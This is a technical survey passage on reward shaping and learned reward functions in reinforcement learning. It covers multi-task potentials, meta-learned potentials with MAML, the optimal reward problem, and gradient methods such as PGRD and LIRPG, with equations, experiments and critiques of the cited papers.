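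The agents trained in workspaces of 10 by 10 or 15 by 15 units and were then tested in one of 40 by 40, where the shortest route to the target takes 69 steps. Agents without training needed over 100,000 steps to first find the target. Agents trained on one task needed just over 70,000 at most, and those trained on six needed between 20,000 and 40,000. In another series, where three beacons surrounded the target in a triangle, agents needed about 25,000 steps or fewer after one training task.

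The gain lasted only for the first few episodes. Trained agents needed about as many episodes to converge as agents whose values all started at 500, and slightly more than agents whose values started at 0. Konidaris and colleagues suggest that the trained agents had to unlearn overly optimistic estimates.

For $L$ to be useful, the tasks must also give reward for the same thing, a condition that Konidaris and colleagues call *reward-linked*. If one building rewards the robot for finding heat and the next for finding cold, the values learned in the first will lead it away from the reward in the second. Even when the reward stays the same, the potential can mislead an agent if a sensor changes its meaning. In one test, the beacon stood on the target during training and at a random place afterwards. Agents that followed it took up to nearly four times as long to find the target for the first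 time as agents without training, and more training made this worse. Konidaris and Barto had already warned in *Autonomous Shaping* (2005), the technical report behind the 2006 paper, that an unfortunate set of training tasks could leave an agent worse off than no training. When the beacon's position still had some connection with the target, however, the agents recovered after the first episode and overtook untrained ones within a few more.

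### When the tasks disagree

Snel and Whiteson, in *Learning Potential Functions and their Representations for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, published in 2014, likewise used potentials to store knowledge that remains valid across many tasks. Zou and colleagues group this work with that of Konidaris and Barto, because both first learn the optimal values of each task and then fit one potential to all of them. If the fit minimizes the squared error and the tasks count equally, the best potential for a state is the average of its optimal values:

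$$\Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}_i\left[V_i^*(s)\right]$$

For example, a corridor might have five cells, with the goal just beyond the left end in half the tasks and just beyond the right end in the other half. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, and $\gamma$ is 0.9.

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values, goal on the left | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Values, goal on the right | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
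| Average | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.83 |

Shaping with a task's own values guides an agent in the middle cell toward the goal, whereas shaping with the average over tasks gives it a reward of about −0.08 for a step in either direction. If nine tasks in ten had their goal on the left, the average would rise toward the left, and agents in the remaining tasks would start out in the wrong direction. The optimal policy in those tasks would be unchanged, but agents would take longer to find it.

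This problem arises because the state doesn't include which side the goal is on. If the agent could see the goal, a single function of position and goal could equal the optimal values in both kinds of task without averaging.

One can also search for a potential without fitting values. Before their 2014 paper, Snel and Whiteson did this with an evolutionary algorithm in *Multi-Task Evolutionary Shaping Without Pre-Specified Representations*. The algorithm keeps and varies the shaping functions with the best fitness scores, and it needs no gradient.

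### A potential built for quick adaptation

Zou and colleagues use MAML to learn a potential that a single gradient step can adapt to each task, rather than one that fits every task without adaptation.

Their potential is part of a *dueling Q-network*, a neural network with two outputs, or heads. One head gives a number $V_w(s)$ for the state and the other gives an *advantage* $A_w(s,a)$ for each action, where $w$ stands for the network's weights. The network combines them into an action value:

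$$Q_w(s,a) = V_w(s) + A_w(s,a) - \max_{a'} A_w(s,a')$$

Without the last term, one could add 5 to every $V$ and subtract 5 from every $A$ and leave $Q$ unchanged, so $Q$ would not determine $V$. With the term, taking the maximum over actions gives $V_w(s) = \max_a Q_w(s,a)$. So once the network has learned $Q^*$, its value head outputs $V^*$, the potential that Zou and colleagues aim for.

Each round of meta-training starts with a batch of tasks. In each task $i$ the agent acts mostly greedily according to $Q_w$ and stores its moves in a *replay buffer*, a memory from which it can learn repeatedly. The inner update then takes one gradient step on that task:

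$$w_i = w - \alpha\nabla_w L_i(Q_w), \qquad L_i(Q) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(R_i(s,a,s') + \gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right)^2\right]$$

$L_i$ is the usual loss of Q-learning. The outer update changes the shared starting weights so that the adapted networks have a low loss:

$$w \leftarrow w - \beta\nabla_w\,\mathbb{E}_i\left[L_i(Q_{w_i})\right]$$

Averaging minimizes $\mathbb{E}_i[L_i(Q_w)]$ instead, the loss before any adaptation.

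Zou and colleagues used a different outer loss in the 2019 version, $\mathbb{E}_i\left[(Q_w - Q_{w_i})^2\right]$. This loss is small whenever the inner step hardly changes the network's predictions, even if they are inaccurate. The 2021 loss measures the adapted network's errors, which matches the stated aim better.

MAML can still end up averaging across tasks. Suppose the network had a single weight $w$ and each task had the loss $\frac{h}{2}(w - c_i)^2$, with the same $h$ but its own best weight $c_i$. One gradient step multiplies the distance to $c_i$ by $1-\alpha h$ in every task, so the best starting weight is still the average of the $c_i$. From there, the agent moves toward its own task's best weight. MAML can find a better start than the average only if the tasks' losses differ in shape, as they can in a neural network.

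Both outer losses measure errors in predicted value, not how fast an agent learns with the potential, and no agent receives a shaped reward during meta-training. The bilevel problem is therefore value prediction, and its relevance to shaping depends on whether $V^*$ is a good potential, which is true for some learners but not others.

### Using the potential on a new task

On a new task, Zou and colleagues use the network in one of two ways. In the *shaping only* case, they discard the advantage head, freeze the value head and train a fresh agent with $V_w$ as its potential. The new agent can have different actions and use a different algorithm. Freezing the value head does not match meta-training, which optimized the network for its performance after a gradient step. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that their objective is not equivalent to Q-learning, but they still expect the frozen potential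 to be much better than a random one.

A frozen potential satisfies the time-pairing rule automatically. It may not satisfy the terminal rule, because both versions of the paper define the shaping reward without an exception for final states. In the pole-balancing task, where every upright step earns 1, a network trained on many poles assigns high values to most states. If the final state keeps its potential when the pole falls, the agent loses less reward than it should.

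If the actions are the same as in training, the agent can keep the advantage head and adapt both heads as it learns. It alternates between two updates:

1. It adjusts $A(s,a)$ toward $R'(s,a,s') + \gamma\max_{a'}A(s',a')$, where $R'$ is the task reward plus shaping with the current $V$ as potential.
2. It adjusts $V(s)$ toward $V(s) + \max_a A(s,a)$, holding that target fixed during the step.

The potential now changes while the agent replays old moves. For each replayed move, the agent computes $\gamma V(s') - V(s)$ using the current $V$ for both terms. This does not meet Devlin and Kudenko's time-pairing rule, which requires the version of $V$ from when the agent arrived in each state. Because $V$ may change again before the agent replays the next move of the same episode, the shaping rewards along an episode need not cancel.

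The optimum survives for another reason, which the appendix of the 2019 version supplies. Write $Q = A + V$ and insert the shaping reward into the error that drives the first update:

$$R + \gamma V(s') - V(s) + \gamma\max_{a'}A(s',a') - A(s,a) = R + \gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

The right-hand side is the Q-learning error on the original task. This holds for every update and any version of $V$, so the agent never has to add up shaping rewards from different versions. The argument also applies to multi-step returns if the agent uses the same $V$ for all the shaping in an update. It would not apply if the buffer stored shaped rewards, because old entries would contain old potentials.

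Changing the potential temporarily disturbs the estimates. Suppose $V$ is 0 in the state next to a goal worth 1, and the agent has correctly learned $A = 1$ for stepping into the goal. The second update moves $V$ toward 1. If $V$ jumped straight to 1, $A + V$ would be 2, and the agent would have to lower $A$ to 0 to correct the estimate. The order of the actions in that state never changes, but the states before it learn from the inflated value until the estimate is corrected.

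The identity also qualifies Zou and colleagues' explanation for their gains. They compare their method with ordinary Q-learning from the same starting weights, which they call vanilla MAML, and credit the difference to the extra help from shaped rewards. But the shaped error equals the unshaped error for $A + V$. The methods differ in how they divide learning between the two heads, and that division could explain the gains.

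### Poles, mazes and CoinRun

The 2021 experiments used three families of tasks, with five runs for each result:

| Tasks | What varies | Training tasks | Unseen test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | Pole length, from 0.25 to 5 | 500 | 40 |
| 8-by-8 mazes | Start, goal and obstacles | 1,000 | 40 |
| CoinRun, a video game played from pixels | Layout of the level | 2,000 | 1,000 |

All methods had the same number of moves and updates for meta-training. The closest competing method trained one deep Q-learning agent on data from all tasks. Zou and colleagues call this theoretically equivalent to fitting one potential to separately solved tasks. The two are equivalent if the state identifies the task, but otherwise the agent learns from next-state values that already mix the tasks. In the corridor above, with equal data from both kinds of task, it would give the end cells a value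 of 0.91 instead of the average of 0.83.

Their method learned faster than this baseline on all three families, whether the potential was frozen or adapting. It also beat vanilla MAML, a version without the dueling heads, and the averaging approach with Rainbow, a stronger variant of deep Q-learning. In the maze tests, disagreement between tasks is probably not the main reason for the gap, because the input shows the goal and the obstacles, so one function could in principle fit every maze. Another possible reason, which Zou and colleagues offer, is that the training budget was small by the standards of deep reinforcement learning. Three baselines that can learn only from fresh data caught up when given much more of it.

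In the mazes, the learned potential outperformed potentials based on straight-line distance to the goal and on distance in grid moves, and both of those outperformed no shaping. Agents that used a randomly initialized network as the potential still had a median return of zero after the same number of updates as the others. Such a network is a valid potential, so it left the optimal policy unchanged, but the agents were still far from that policy.

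The learned potential was far from exact. On an unseen maze, its values rose toward the goal, but more steeply than the discount factor of 0.99 implies, and squares equally far from the goal had different values.

The 2021 paper gives its results mostly as learning curves. The 2019 version reports that, for the poles, the adapting method reached the maximum return of 200 after 4 update steps, compared with 8 for MAML. This may overstate the advantage, because in the maze experiments Zou and colleagues count one update of $A$ and one of $V$ as a single step. If they counted the same way for the poles, both methods needed 8 updates.

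The clearest evidence that the potential itself helps comes from an experiment that changed the available actions. Zou and colleagues trained the network on pole-balancing tasks with two actions, pushing left or right at a fixed force, and then used its frozen value head as the potential for agents that could choose any force. These agents used DDPG, an algorithm for continuous actions, and started with random weights, so only the potential carried over. They reached the maximum return faster than unshaped agents, whose returns at first fell below 25.

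### Environments with different kinds of state

Zou's tasks all describe their states in the same form. Hua, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *HMRL*, learned a potential for tasks that do not, such as one hallway seen through the agent's eyes and another seen whole from outside. A function $h$ maps the states of every environment into a common space, and the potential $\phi$ is defined there:

$$F = \gamma\phi(h(s';z)) - \phi(h(s;z))$$

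Here $z$ contains fixed facts about the environment, such as its size. In the hallway task, $h$ lists the coordinates of the agent and the target. In the mazes, it converts these coordinates to positions on a small map shared by all the mazes. Since $z$ does not change within a task, $\phi(h(s;z))$ depends only on the state and is still an ordinary potential.

Hua and colleagues train $\phi$ to predict the average return from all states that share an embedding. They would prefer to use the optimal values but use the returns their agents obtain. Their formula for the return includes the shaping rewards. With a terminal potential of zero, the shaped return from a state is its true return $G$ minus $\phi$, so the fit settles where $\phi = G - \phi$, at half the true return. This potential still ranks the states correctly, but it guides the agent less strongly than the full return would.

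Their invariance proof also has a gap, because it omits the leftover term for the last state. Episodes in the hallway end at the target or after 80 steps, so the terminal potential would have to be zero for invariance to hold.

The agents learned each task with PPO. HMRL learned faster than MAML extended with Meta-SGD, two methods designed for sparse rewards, and a version of itself without the common embedding. Hua and colleagues note that shaping leaves the gradient of the expected return unchanged, so any effect of the potential must have come through sampling noise or PPO's learned critic.

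They then took the trained system to a new hallway map, where the transferred potential was highest at a point other than the target. Agents with a first-person view tended to drift toward this "misleading" point, while agents that saw the whole scene did not. The misleading point disappeared after the system adjusted the potential on the new task.

### Tuning a potential during one training run

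The outer level can also learn from the progress of the agent being shaped, without any earlier tasks. *Automated Reward Shaping via Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Pressurizer Level Control* (Seoung and Lee, 2026) does this on a simulator of a nuclear power plant. The pressurizer is the vessel that regulates the pressure and water level of the reactor's coolant. The agent moves two valves to bring the water level to 50% from about 70% or 30%. It uses soft actor-critic, which trains a critic on replayed moves and rewards the policy for staying somewhat random.

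The potential is a piecewise-linear function of the water level alone, with five points. It has seven adjustable parameters: the positions of the five points and the heights of two of them. The peak height is fixed. Every ten episodes, a second network takes the average tracking error and average safety violation as inputs and outputs new values for the seven parameters. Its reward is minus a weighted sum of those two averages, with a further penalty if the water level goes out of bounds. It learns to reproduce its past outputs, with more weight on those that worked better than expected.

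Unlike Zou and colleagues, Seoung and Lee therefore score the potential by the agent's actual performance. They ran four weightings of tracking error against violations for each starting level, about 10,000 episodes per run. The table gives averages over the last 200 episodes:

| Weights, error : violation | Squared error, from 70% | Violation, from 70% | Squared error, from 30% | Violation, from 30% |
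|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:0 | 303.5 | 1.414 | 50.7 | 4.056 |
| 1:10 | 266.8 | 0.011 | 67.6 | 3.655 |
| 1:20 | 293.2 | 0.517 | 88.4 | 2.904 |
| 1:30 | 270.9 | 0.188 | 94.1 | 1.432 |

The violation is how far the level falls below 50%, except in the bottom right entry, which gives the overshoot. Seoung and Lee conclude that the 1:10 weighting improved both accuracy and safety from the higher starting level. But if potentials leave the optimal policy unchanged, the difference in final results needs an explanation.

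The runs may have had different tasks. The task reward contains its own weights for squared error and undershoot, and Seoung and Lee don't state whether these changed along with the outer weights. If they did, each row has its own optimal policy, and we would expect the steady trade-off in the runs from 30% even without shaping.

If the task reward was the same throughout, the agents had probably not finished learning. A water level that stayed at 70% would have a squared error of 400, so averages of 267 to 304 do not suggest that the agents brought the water promptly to 50% and held it there. Invariance applies only to the best policy, so two agents that have not learned it can differ in any way. Chance may also explain part of the difference. Seoung and Lee report one figure per weighting with no measure of spread, and the squared errors for runs starting at 70% fall, rise and fall again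 as the weight on violations increases.

Another possibility is a violated condition, since Seoung and Lee do not set the terminal potential to zero. The effect is probably minor for episodes that run to their time limit of 1,200 steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$, even the largest potential, 10 after scaling, would leave a term of less than 0.0001. An episode that ends early because the level went out of bounds can leave a larger term.

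They do keep the shaping reward out of the replay buffer and compute it when they update the critic. If both terms use the current potential, the argument about Zou's adapting method applies here too. However, the potential changes more abruptly than in Zou's method, where the value head moves by small gradient steps. The outer network can output a quite different potential every ten episodes, and the critic then has to relearn the difference.

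Every run in the table used shaping. The "baseline" that the 1:10 run outperformed is the 1:0 run, which also had a learned potential. The table therefore compares four ways of scoring a shaper but does not measure what shaping contributed.

Seoung and Lee also suggest that the outer network placed the potential's peak off target to compensate for the water's delayed response, for example at 54.9% for water coming down from 70%. The peaks show no such pattern across the runs, since two of the four for each starting level lie above 50% and two below. In the 1:30 run from 30%, the potential became a high plateau, which they describe as maximizing the shaping gradient everywhere. But a plateau has almost no gradient. Between water levels of 2.4% and 99.4%, this one varies by only 0.1 after scaling, so by the end of the run the shaping gave the agent almost no guidance.

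## Treating the agent's reward as a free variable

Seoung and Lee scored their shaping by the agent's performance, but their outer network was restricted to potentials. A designer who cares only about performance can drop that restriction and let the optimizer pick any reward function. Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis, Andrew Barto and Jonathan Sorg posed the problem this way in 2009 and 2010, and the later gradient methods for learned rewards build on their formulation.

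### The optimal reward problem

The idea came from evolution, which selects animals for leaving offspring, although animals also like many other things, such as food and play. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, simulated this with an agent on a 6-by-6 grid that has food in one corner and water in another, with the corners varying between lifetimes. The agent scores a point for each step it is not hungry, and eating relieves hunger for one step. Drinking scores nothing, but a thirsty agent cannot eat, and after a drink thirst returns with probability 0.1 on each step.

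The agents learned by Q-learning for 75,000 steps. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigns a number to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. The best one was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry agent thus loses 0.04 more per step if it is also thirsty, although thirst isn't counted in the score. Every reward function that beat the best hunger-only reward had a thirst penalty of this kind, and scores were highest when the penalty was 0.04. Some other reward functions kept the agents free of thirst for much longer, but those agents ate too rarely.

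A longer article from 2010 by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, gives the general definition. Let $A(r)$ be an agent that learns or plans with the reward function $r$, let $P$ be a distribution over environments $M$, and let $h$ be the history of everything the agent does in its lifetime. The designer scores the history by $U(h)$, for example the number of meals. An optimal reward function is

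$$r^* = \arg\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P}\; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r), M\rangle}\left[U(h)\right],$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of reward functions under consideration and $\langle A(r), M\rangle$ is the distribution of histories that the agent produces in $M$. The agent receives $r$ in place of the task reward $R$, so the shaping reward is the difference $r - R$. Papers in this tradition call the task reward *extrinsic* and the reward that the designer adds or substitutes *intrinsic*.

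The inner level of the bilevel problem was a policy that maximizes the shaped return, but in this definition it is the agent's actual behavior, including its mistakes and slow learning. A reward that makes the agent learn faster therefore gets a better score, even if training would eventually lead to the same policy without it.

Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012) state two immediate consequences in *Strong Mitigation*. If $\mathcal{R}$ contains the task reward, then $r^*$ cannot do worse than the task reward, because $r^*$ is the highest-scoring reward in $\mathcal{R}$. If the agent is unlimited, meaning that it already behaves as well as possible with the task reward, then $r^*$ cannot do better, so only limited agents can gain from a different reward.

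### Why a limited agent can need a different reward

A second example in the 2010 article shows a large gain. A bird lives on a 3-by-3 grid whose rows are dead-end corridors, connected on the left. There is a worm at the right end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two. The bird sees a worm only when it is on the same square. It learns a model of its environment from experience and can plan any number of steps ahead, but it wrongly treats its current observation as the complete state.

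With the task reward, 1 for each worm, this agent typically eats one worm and then gets stuck. Its model predicts food where it has found food before, whereas the next worm is always somewhere else. Singh and colleagues therefore considered rewards with a second term:

$$r = \beta_F\,\phi_F + \beta_c\left(1 - \frac{1}{c}\right)$$

Here $\phi_F$ is 1 just after the agent eats and 0 otherwise, and $c$ is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same state. The best weights they found were $\beta_F = 0.147$ and $\beta_c = 0.989$. With these weights, eating a worm adds 0.147 to the reward, while repeating an action last taken in that state ten steps ago adds 0.89. The agent is therefore rewarded mostly for doing what it has not done recently, which makes it search the corridors one after another.

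Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, ran the same agents for longer and added one that keeps track of where the worm could be:

| Agent | Worms in a lifetime of 10,000 steps | Worms per 1,000 steps, over 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 60.5 | 6.0 |
| Task reward | 1.1 | 0.009 |
| Best reward found | 408.7 | 74.5 |
| Agent that tracks possible worm locations | – | 115.3 |

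The new reward compensates for the agent's inaccurate model but does not make the model more accurate. With this reward, the agent achieves about 65% of what the better-informed agent does.

A potential could not have done the same for this agent, which plans by solving a decision process with its own estimated transition probabilities. The theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell holds for any transition probabilities, including mistaken ones, so adding a potential difference to the planner's reward leaves the plan unchanged and the bird stuck. Singh and colleagues argue more generally that a guarantee about optimal policies is of little use to an agent that cannot attain them.

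They also discuss a grid with two boxes, in which food appears only in the second half of a 20,000-step lifetime. The best reward they found penalizes hunger less when the agent is opening a box, so the agent practises during the first half and already knows how to open boxes when food appears. A potential could encourage this practice only at first, because all actions have the same true value while there is no food. Once a Q-learning agent has learned this, it is indifferent between them whatever its potential is.

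Contrary to what Singh and colleagues say, shaping with a potential can change behaviour persistently if the agent plans only a few steps ahead. As with truncated returns, the potential of the last state then estimates what lies beyond the agent's horizon, and learning does not remove its effect. Game programs use such estimates, called leaf-evaluation heuristics. In *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2011) showed that in many planning agents an unrestricted reward can reproduce the behaviour of any such heuristic, and can also produce behaviour that no such heuristic can. This extra freedom improved performance when the agent had faults besides a short horizon.

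The size of the gain depends on how limited the agent is. In another of the 2010 experiments, the bird could see the worm but planned only $d$ steps ahead. With $d = 0$ it acted at random under any reward, and with $d = 8$ or more the task reward was already optimal. At depths in between, the best reward helped a great deal, in some cases at least as much as planning two steps further. Practical learners are almost always between these extremes, if only because their training ends before they find an optimal policy.

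### Gradients through a planner

Singh and colleagues found their rewards by trying thousands of candidates, which is impractical for a reward with many parameters. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, replaced the search with a gradient method, PGRD (policy gradient for reward design). They describe it as the first algorithm to improve a reward function during a single agent's lifetime. Dabney and Barto (2010), in *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization*, also computed the gradient of an agent's score with respect to its reward function, aiming for good performance across a distribution of tasks.

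The agent in PGRD has no learned policy. At every step it plans $d$ steps ahead with the current reward $r_\eta$ and chooses actions by softmax on the planned values. The reward parameters $\eta$ therefore determine the policy, and the gradient splits into two factors. One measures how the true return responds to the policy, and standard policy-gradient methods estimate it from experience. The other measures how the policy responds to the reward. It requires the derivative of the planned values, which obeys a recursion much like planning itself:

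$$\nabla_\eta Q^d(o,a) = \nabla_\eta r_\eta(o,a) + \gamma\sum_{o'} T(o' \mid o,a)\,\nabla_\eta Q^{d-1}(o', b^*(o'))$$

Here $o$ is the agent's observation, $T$ is its model and $b^*(o')$ is the best action at $o'$ with one fewer step of planning. Sorg and colleagues proved that, under some technical conditions, the reward parameters converge to a point that is typically near a local optimum of the true return.

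They also proved how much an unrestricted reward can do. Suppose the designer wants the planned values to equal some arbitrary table $C(o,a)$. With unlimited planning, the reward

$$r(o,a) = C(o,a) - \gamma\sum_{o'} T(o' \mid o,a)\,\max_{a'} C(o',a')$$

achieves this, whatever the model $T$. Since a softmax over an arbitrary table can represent any randomized policy, a reward with one entry per observation and action can make the agent do anything. In the bird's corridors, Sorg and colleagues gave the agent a model that lacked the walls. PGRD learned more than ten times as slowly as with a correct model, but agents of every planning depth eventually reached the optimal return. With $d = 0$ the reward table simply is the table of action scores, and PGRD becomes an ordinary policy-gradient method.

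### Gradients through a learning step

Most agents learn a policy rather than plan. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) extended the approach to these agents with an algorithm called LIRPG. A network $F_\eta(s,a)$ gives a reward for each state and action, and the agent trains on $R + \lambda F_\eta$, where $\lambda$ is a fixed weight.

Write $\psi_t$ for $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ and $G_t$ for the sum of discounted task rewards from step $t$ on, as before. After an episode, the agent takes an ordinary policy-gradient step on both rewards together:

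$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha\sum_t\left(G_t + \lambda G^\eta_t\right)\psi_t, \qquad G^\eta_t = \sum_{i \ge t}\gamma^{i-t}F_\eta(s_i,a_i)$$

The outer level then computes the meta-gradient for this one update, again as a product of two factors. Neither $\theta$ nor $G_t$ depends on $\eta$ in this calculation, so only the learned reward contributes to the derivative of the step:

$$\frac{d\theta'}{d\eta} = \alpha\lambda\sum_t \psi_t\sum_{i \ge t}\gamma^{i-t}\,\nabla_\eta F_\eta(s_i,a_i)^{\top}$$

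The other factor is $g' = \nabla_{\theta'}J(\theta')$, the gradient of the true return at the *new* policy. An honest estimate of it needs a new episode. To save data, Zheng and colleagues reuse the old episode and reweight each action by how much likelier the new policy makes it:

$$g' \approx \sum_t G_t\,\frac{\nabla_{\theta'}\pi_{\theta'}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

This corrects for the change in the action's probability but not for the change in which states the policy visits, so it is accurate only for small policy steps. The two factors are also estimated from the same episode, so their sampling errors are correlated and their product is biased.

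Multiplying them and collecting the terms that belong to each learned reward gives

$$\nabla_\eta J(\theta') = \alpha\lambda\sum_i \nabla_\eta F_\eta(s_i,a_i)\sum_{t \le i}\gamma^{i-t}\,\psi_t^{\top}g'.$$

The product $\psi_t^{\top}g'$ is positive if making action $a_t$ more likely would raise the true return. The update therefore raises the learned reward at step $i$ if making the actions up to and including step $i$ more likely would, on balance, raise the true return.

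The earlier task with two actions, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, shows the difference from a potential. Let the learned reward have one adjustable number for each action, $\eta_1$ for the good one and $\eta_2$ for the bad one, both initially zero. When the policy picks each action half the time, its average step is

$$\frac{\alpha}{4}\left(1 + \lambda(\eta_1 - \eta_2)\right).$$

For small $\alpha$, the meta-gradient is about $+\alpha\lambda/16$ for $\eta_1$ and $-\alpha\lambda/16$ for $\eta_2$. The outer level raises the reward for the good action and lowers the reward for the other, so the agent learns faster on average. A potential could change only the noise in this step. In this small case, a larger step size would give the same gain, and the gradient sets no limit on the rewards. Zheng and colleagues keep each learned reward between −1 and 1.

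More generally, the shaped return is now

$$\tilde J(\theta,\eta) = J(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\theta\left[\sum_t\gamma^t F_\eta(s_t,a_t)\right],$$

and the last term depends on the policy, whereas for a potential it was a constant. This dependence gives LIRPG something to optimize and removes the guarantee, because a term that varies with the policy can also move the optimum. With exact gradients and full returns, whatever LIRPG gains comes from the part of the reward that is not a potential difference.

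Zheng and colleagues deliberately gave up policy invariance. They argue that an agent with limited memory, computation or data will not find the optimal policy anyway, and may reach a better policy if the reward changes which policy is optimal. As a safeguard, the outer level counts only task reward. This may not be enough, because each LIRPG update measures the return of a policy that is still learning.

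On 15 Atari video games, LIRPG scored higher than A2C, the actor-critic algorithm it was built on, in every game, and by more than 10% relative to human scores in nine of them. The comparison favored LIRPG because Zheng and colleagues tried 24 combinations of two settings for each game and reported the best, while A2C ran with its default settings. With noisy results and five runs per game, the best of 24 combinations would tend to score higher than a single setting even if the learned reward had no effect. LIRPG also did better than a constant bonus for staying alive, whose size they tuned on two games, in 13 of the 15 games.

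A test on simulated robots is more convincing because LIRPG was not tuned for each task. The robots had to learn to move with PPO, and they received the task reward only once every 20 steps. Over ten runs each, LIRPG improved on plain PPO for four of the five robots and did worse on the fifth, a four-legged one called Ant. When Zheng and colleagues trained the policy on the learned reward alone, it did about as well as with both rewards on three robots, worse on one and better on another. The learned reward had evidently captured much of the task, although a bonus for staying alive does not indicate that the robot should move forward.

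### Rewards for a whole lifetime

LIRPG looks one policy update ahead, so it has little reason to reward an exploratory action that pays off fifty episodes later. Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, returned to the original problem and scored the reward by everything the agent earns in its lifetime:

$$J(\eta) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta_0,\,\mathcal{T}}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t R_t\right]$$

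The sum runs over all $N$ steps of training, across many episodes. Each lifetime starts with a new random policy $\theta_0$ and a new task $\mathcal{T}$, and only the reward function carries over. A recurrent network computes the reward from the whole history of the lifetime, including past task rewards and the ends of episodes. The policy trains only on this learned reward, so the task reward affects it only through the network.

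An exact meta-gradient would have to pass through thousands of policy updates. Zheng and colleagues truncated it after five updates and trained a second recurrent network to predict the task reward remaining in the agent's lifetime. This prediction lets the outer level credit an early discovery for its later benefits.

The experiments used small grid worlds designed to require different kinds of knowledge. In one, an invisible goal stays in the same place for an agent's lifetime of 200 episodes. The learned reward led agents to places they had not yet visited until they found the goal, then back to it in every episode after that. Fixed novelty bonuses also helped agents search, but kept distracting them after they found the goal.

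Another world has three objects, and touching one ends the episode. In each lifetime, A is worth a random amount between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. The learned reward led agents to try A, then C, then whichever was better, and to avoid B throughout. Adding a key that the agent must collect before opening a box raised the number of states above three billion. In that version, agents trained on the task reward never learned to open a box, while agents with the learned reward performed nearly as well as a hand-designed exploration strategy.

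In the last world, the values of A and C swap every 250 episodes. The learned reward became negative for the currently best object a few episodes before each swap. This made the policy more random, so the agent adapted faster when the swap came. Such a reward helps only a learner that needs time to change its policy. It would harm an ideal agent, which would collect the better object until the swap and then switch at once.

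It also violates policy invariance. In the episodes before a swap, the policy that maximizes the learned reward is not the one that maximizes the task reward. Devlin and Kudenko showed that a potential can change over time without violating invariance, but its shaping rewards must cancel along every trajectory, whereas the recurrent network's rewards need not.

When Zheng and colleagues removed the history from the network's input, performance dropped badly. When they used the return of a single episode as the score, instead of the return over the lifetime, performance also dropped in the three worlds with objects, because this score penalizes an agent for trying an object that turns out to be bad.

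The learned reward also worked for agents unlike those it was trained with. In the three-object world, agents still learned from it when their left and right actions were swapped, as were up and down, and when they could move diagonally as well. It worked for Q-learning agents too, although meta-training had used only actor-critic agents. This is possible because the reward depends on the situations the agent brings about rather than the actions it takes, a property it shares with a potential such as that of Zou and colleagues.

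When the actions were unchanged, however, RL² did better than the learned reward. RL² transfers behaviour directly by training a recurrent policy over whole lifetimes, so its agents could already navigate at the start, while agents using the learned reward began with random policies. MAML also started well but ended up behind the learned reward. Both RL² and MAML did poorly when the actions were reversed.

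These comparisons all leave out the computation used to find the reward. The 2020 experiments used 200,000 outer updates, each averaged over 64 parallel lifetimes, while the baselines trained on task reward or novelty bonuses carried nothing over from earlier lifetimes. In 2012, Bratman and colleagues distinguished two cases. In *weak mitigation*, a better reward exists, regardless of how much computation it takes to find. In *strong mitigation*, an agent that uses part of a fixed computing budget to improve its reward outperforms one that uses the whole budget to plan with the task reward. They reported strong mitigation in small grid worlds and in Othello, with equal limits on computing time per decision. A much larger search can be worthwhile if many later agents reuse the reward.

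### Later gradient methods

In *Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid the awkward part of LIRPG, which is differentiating through the agent's learning. Their learned reward is a weighted count of events, such as eating or drinking. They adjust the weights so that the learned reward's policy gradient points in the same direction as the task reward's. The main term of their update is nearly the same as LIRPG's, except that it takes the task gradient at the old policy instead of the new one. They report faster learning than their baselines in five test domains.

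Wang and colleagues also say that aligning the two gradients can achieve policy invariance. That would require the gradients to point in the same direction at every policy. The method compares them only at the policies the agent passes through, and two objectives can have matching gradient directions at those policies but different optima.

Work from 2026 treats the learned reward as one case of a broader bilevel problem. Bahrpeyma groups PGRD and LIRPG with the methods that learn weights for a designer's shaping reward, and notes that Hu and colleagues' version of the weighting approach has no theorem guaranteeing that it preserves the optimal policies. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) puts reward parameters at the outer level and an agent with a bonus for randomness at the inner level. The best inner policy is then a softmax over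 action values, and this closed form avoids the matrix of second derivatives that an implicit gradient would otherwise need.

This method evaluates the outer loss at the inner optimum, so it does not account for the slow and faulty learning that motivated Singh and colleagues. If the outer loss were the true return and the agent could represent any policy, a learned reward could do little more than offset the bonus for randomness. The formulation also permits other outer losses, for which it is more useful.

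PGRD and LIRPG also need access to the agent's internals, because they differentiate its planner or its update. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (2026) addresses the case where the inner learner is a black box.

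## Learning how much weight to give a shaping reward

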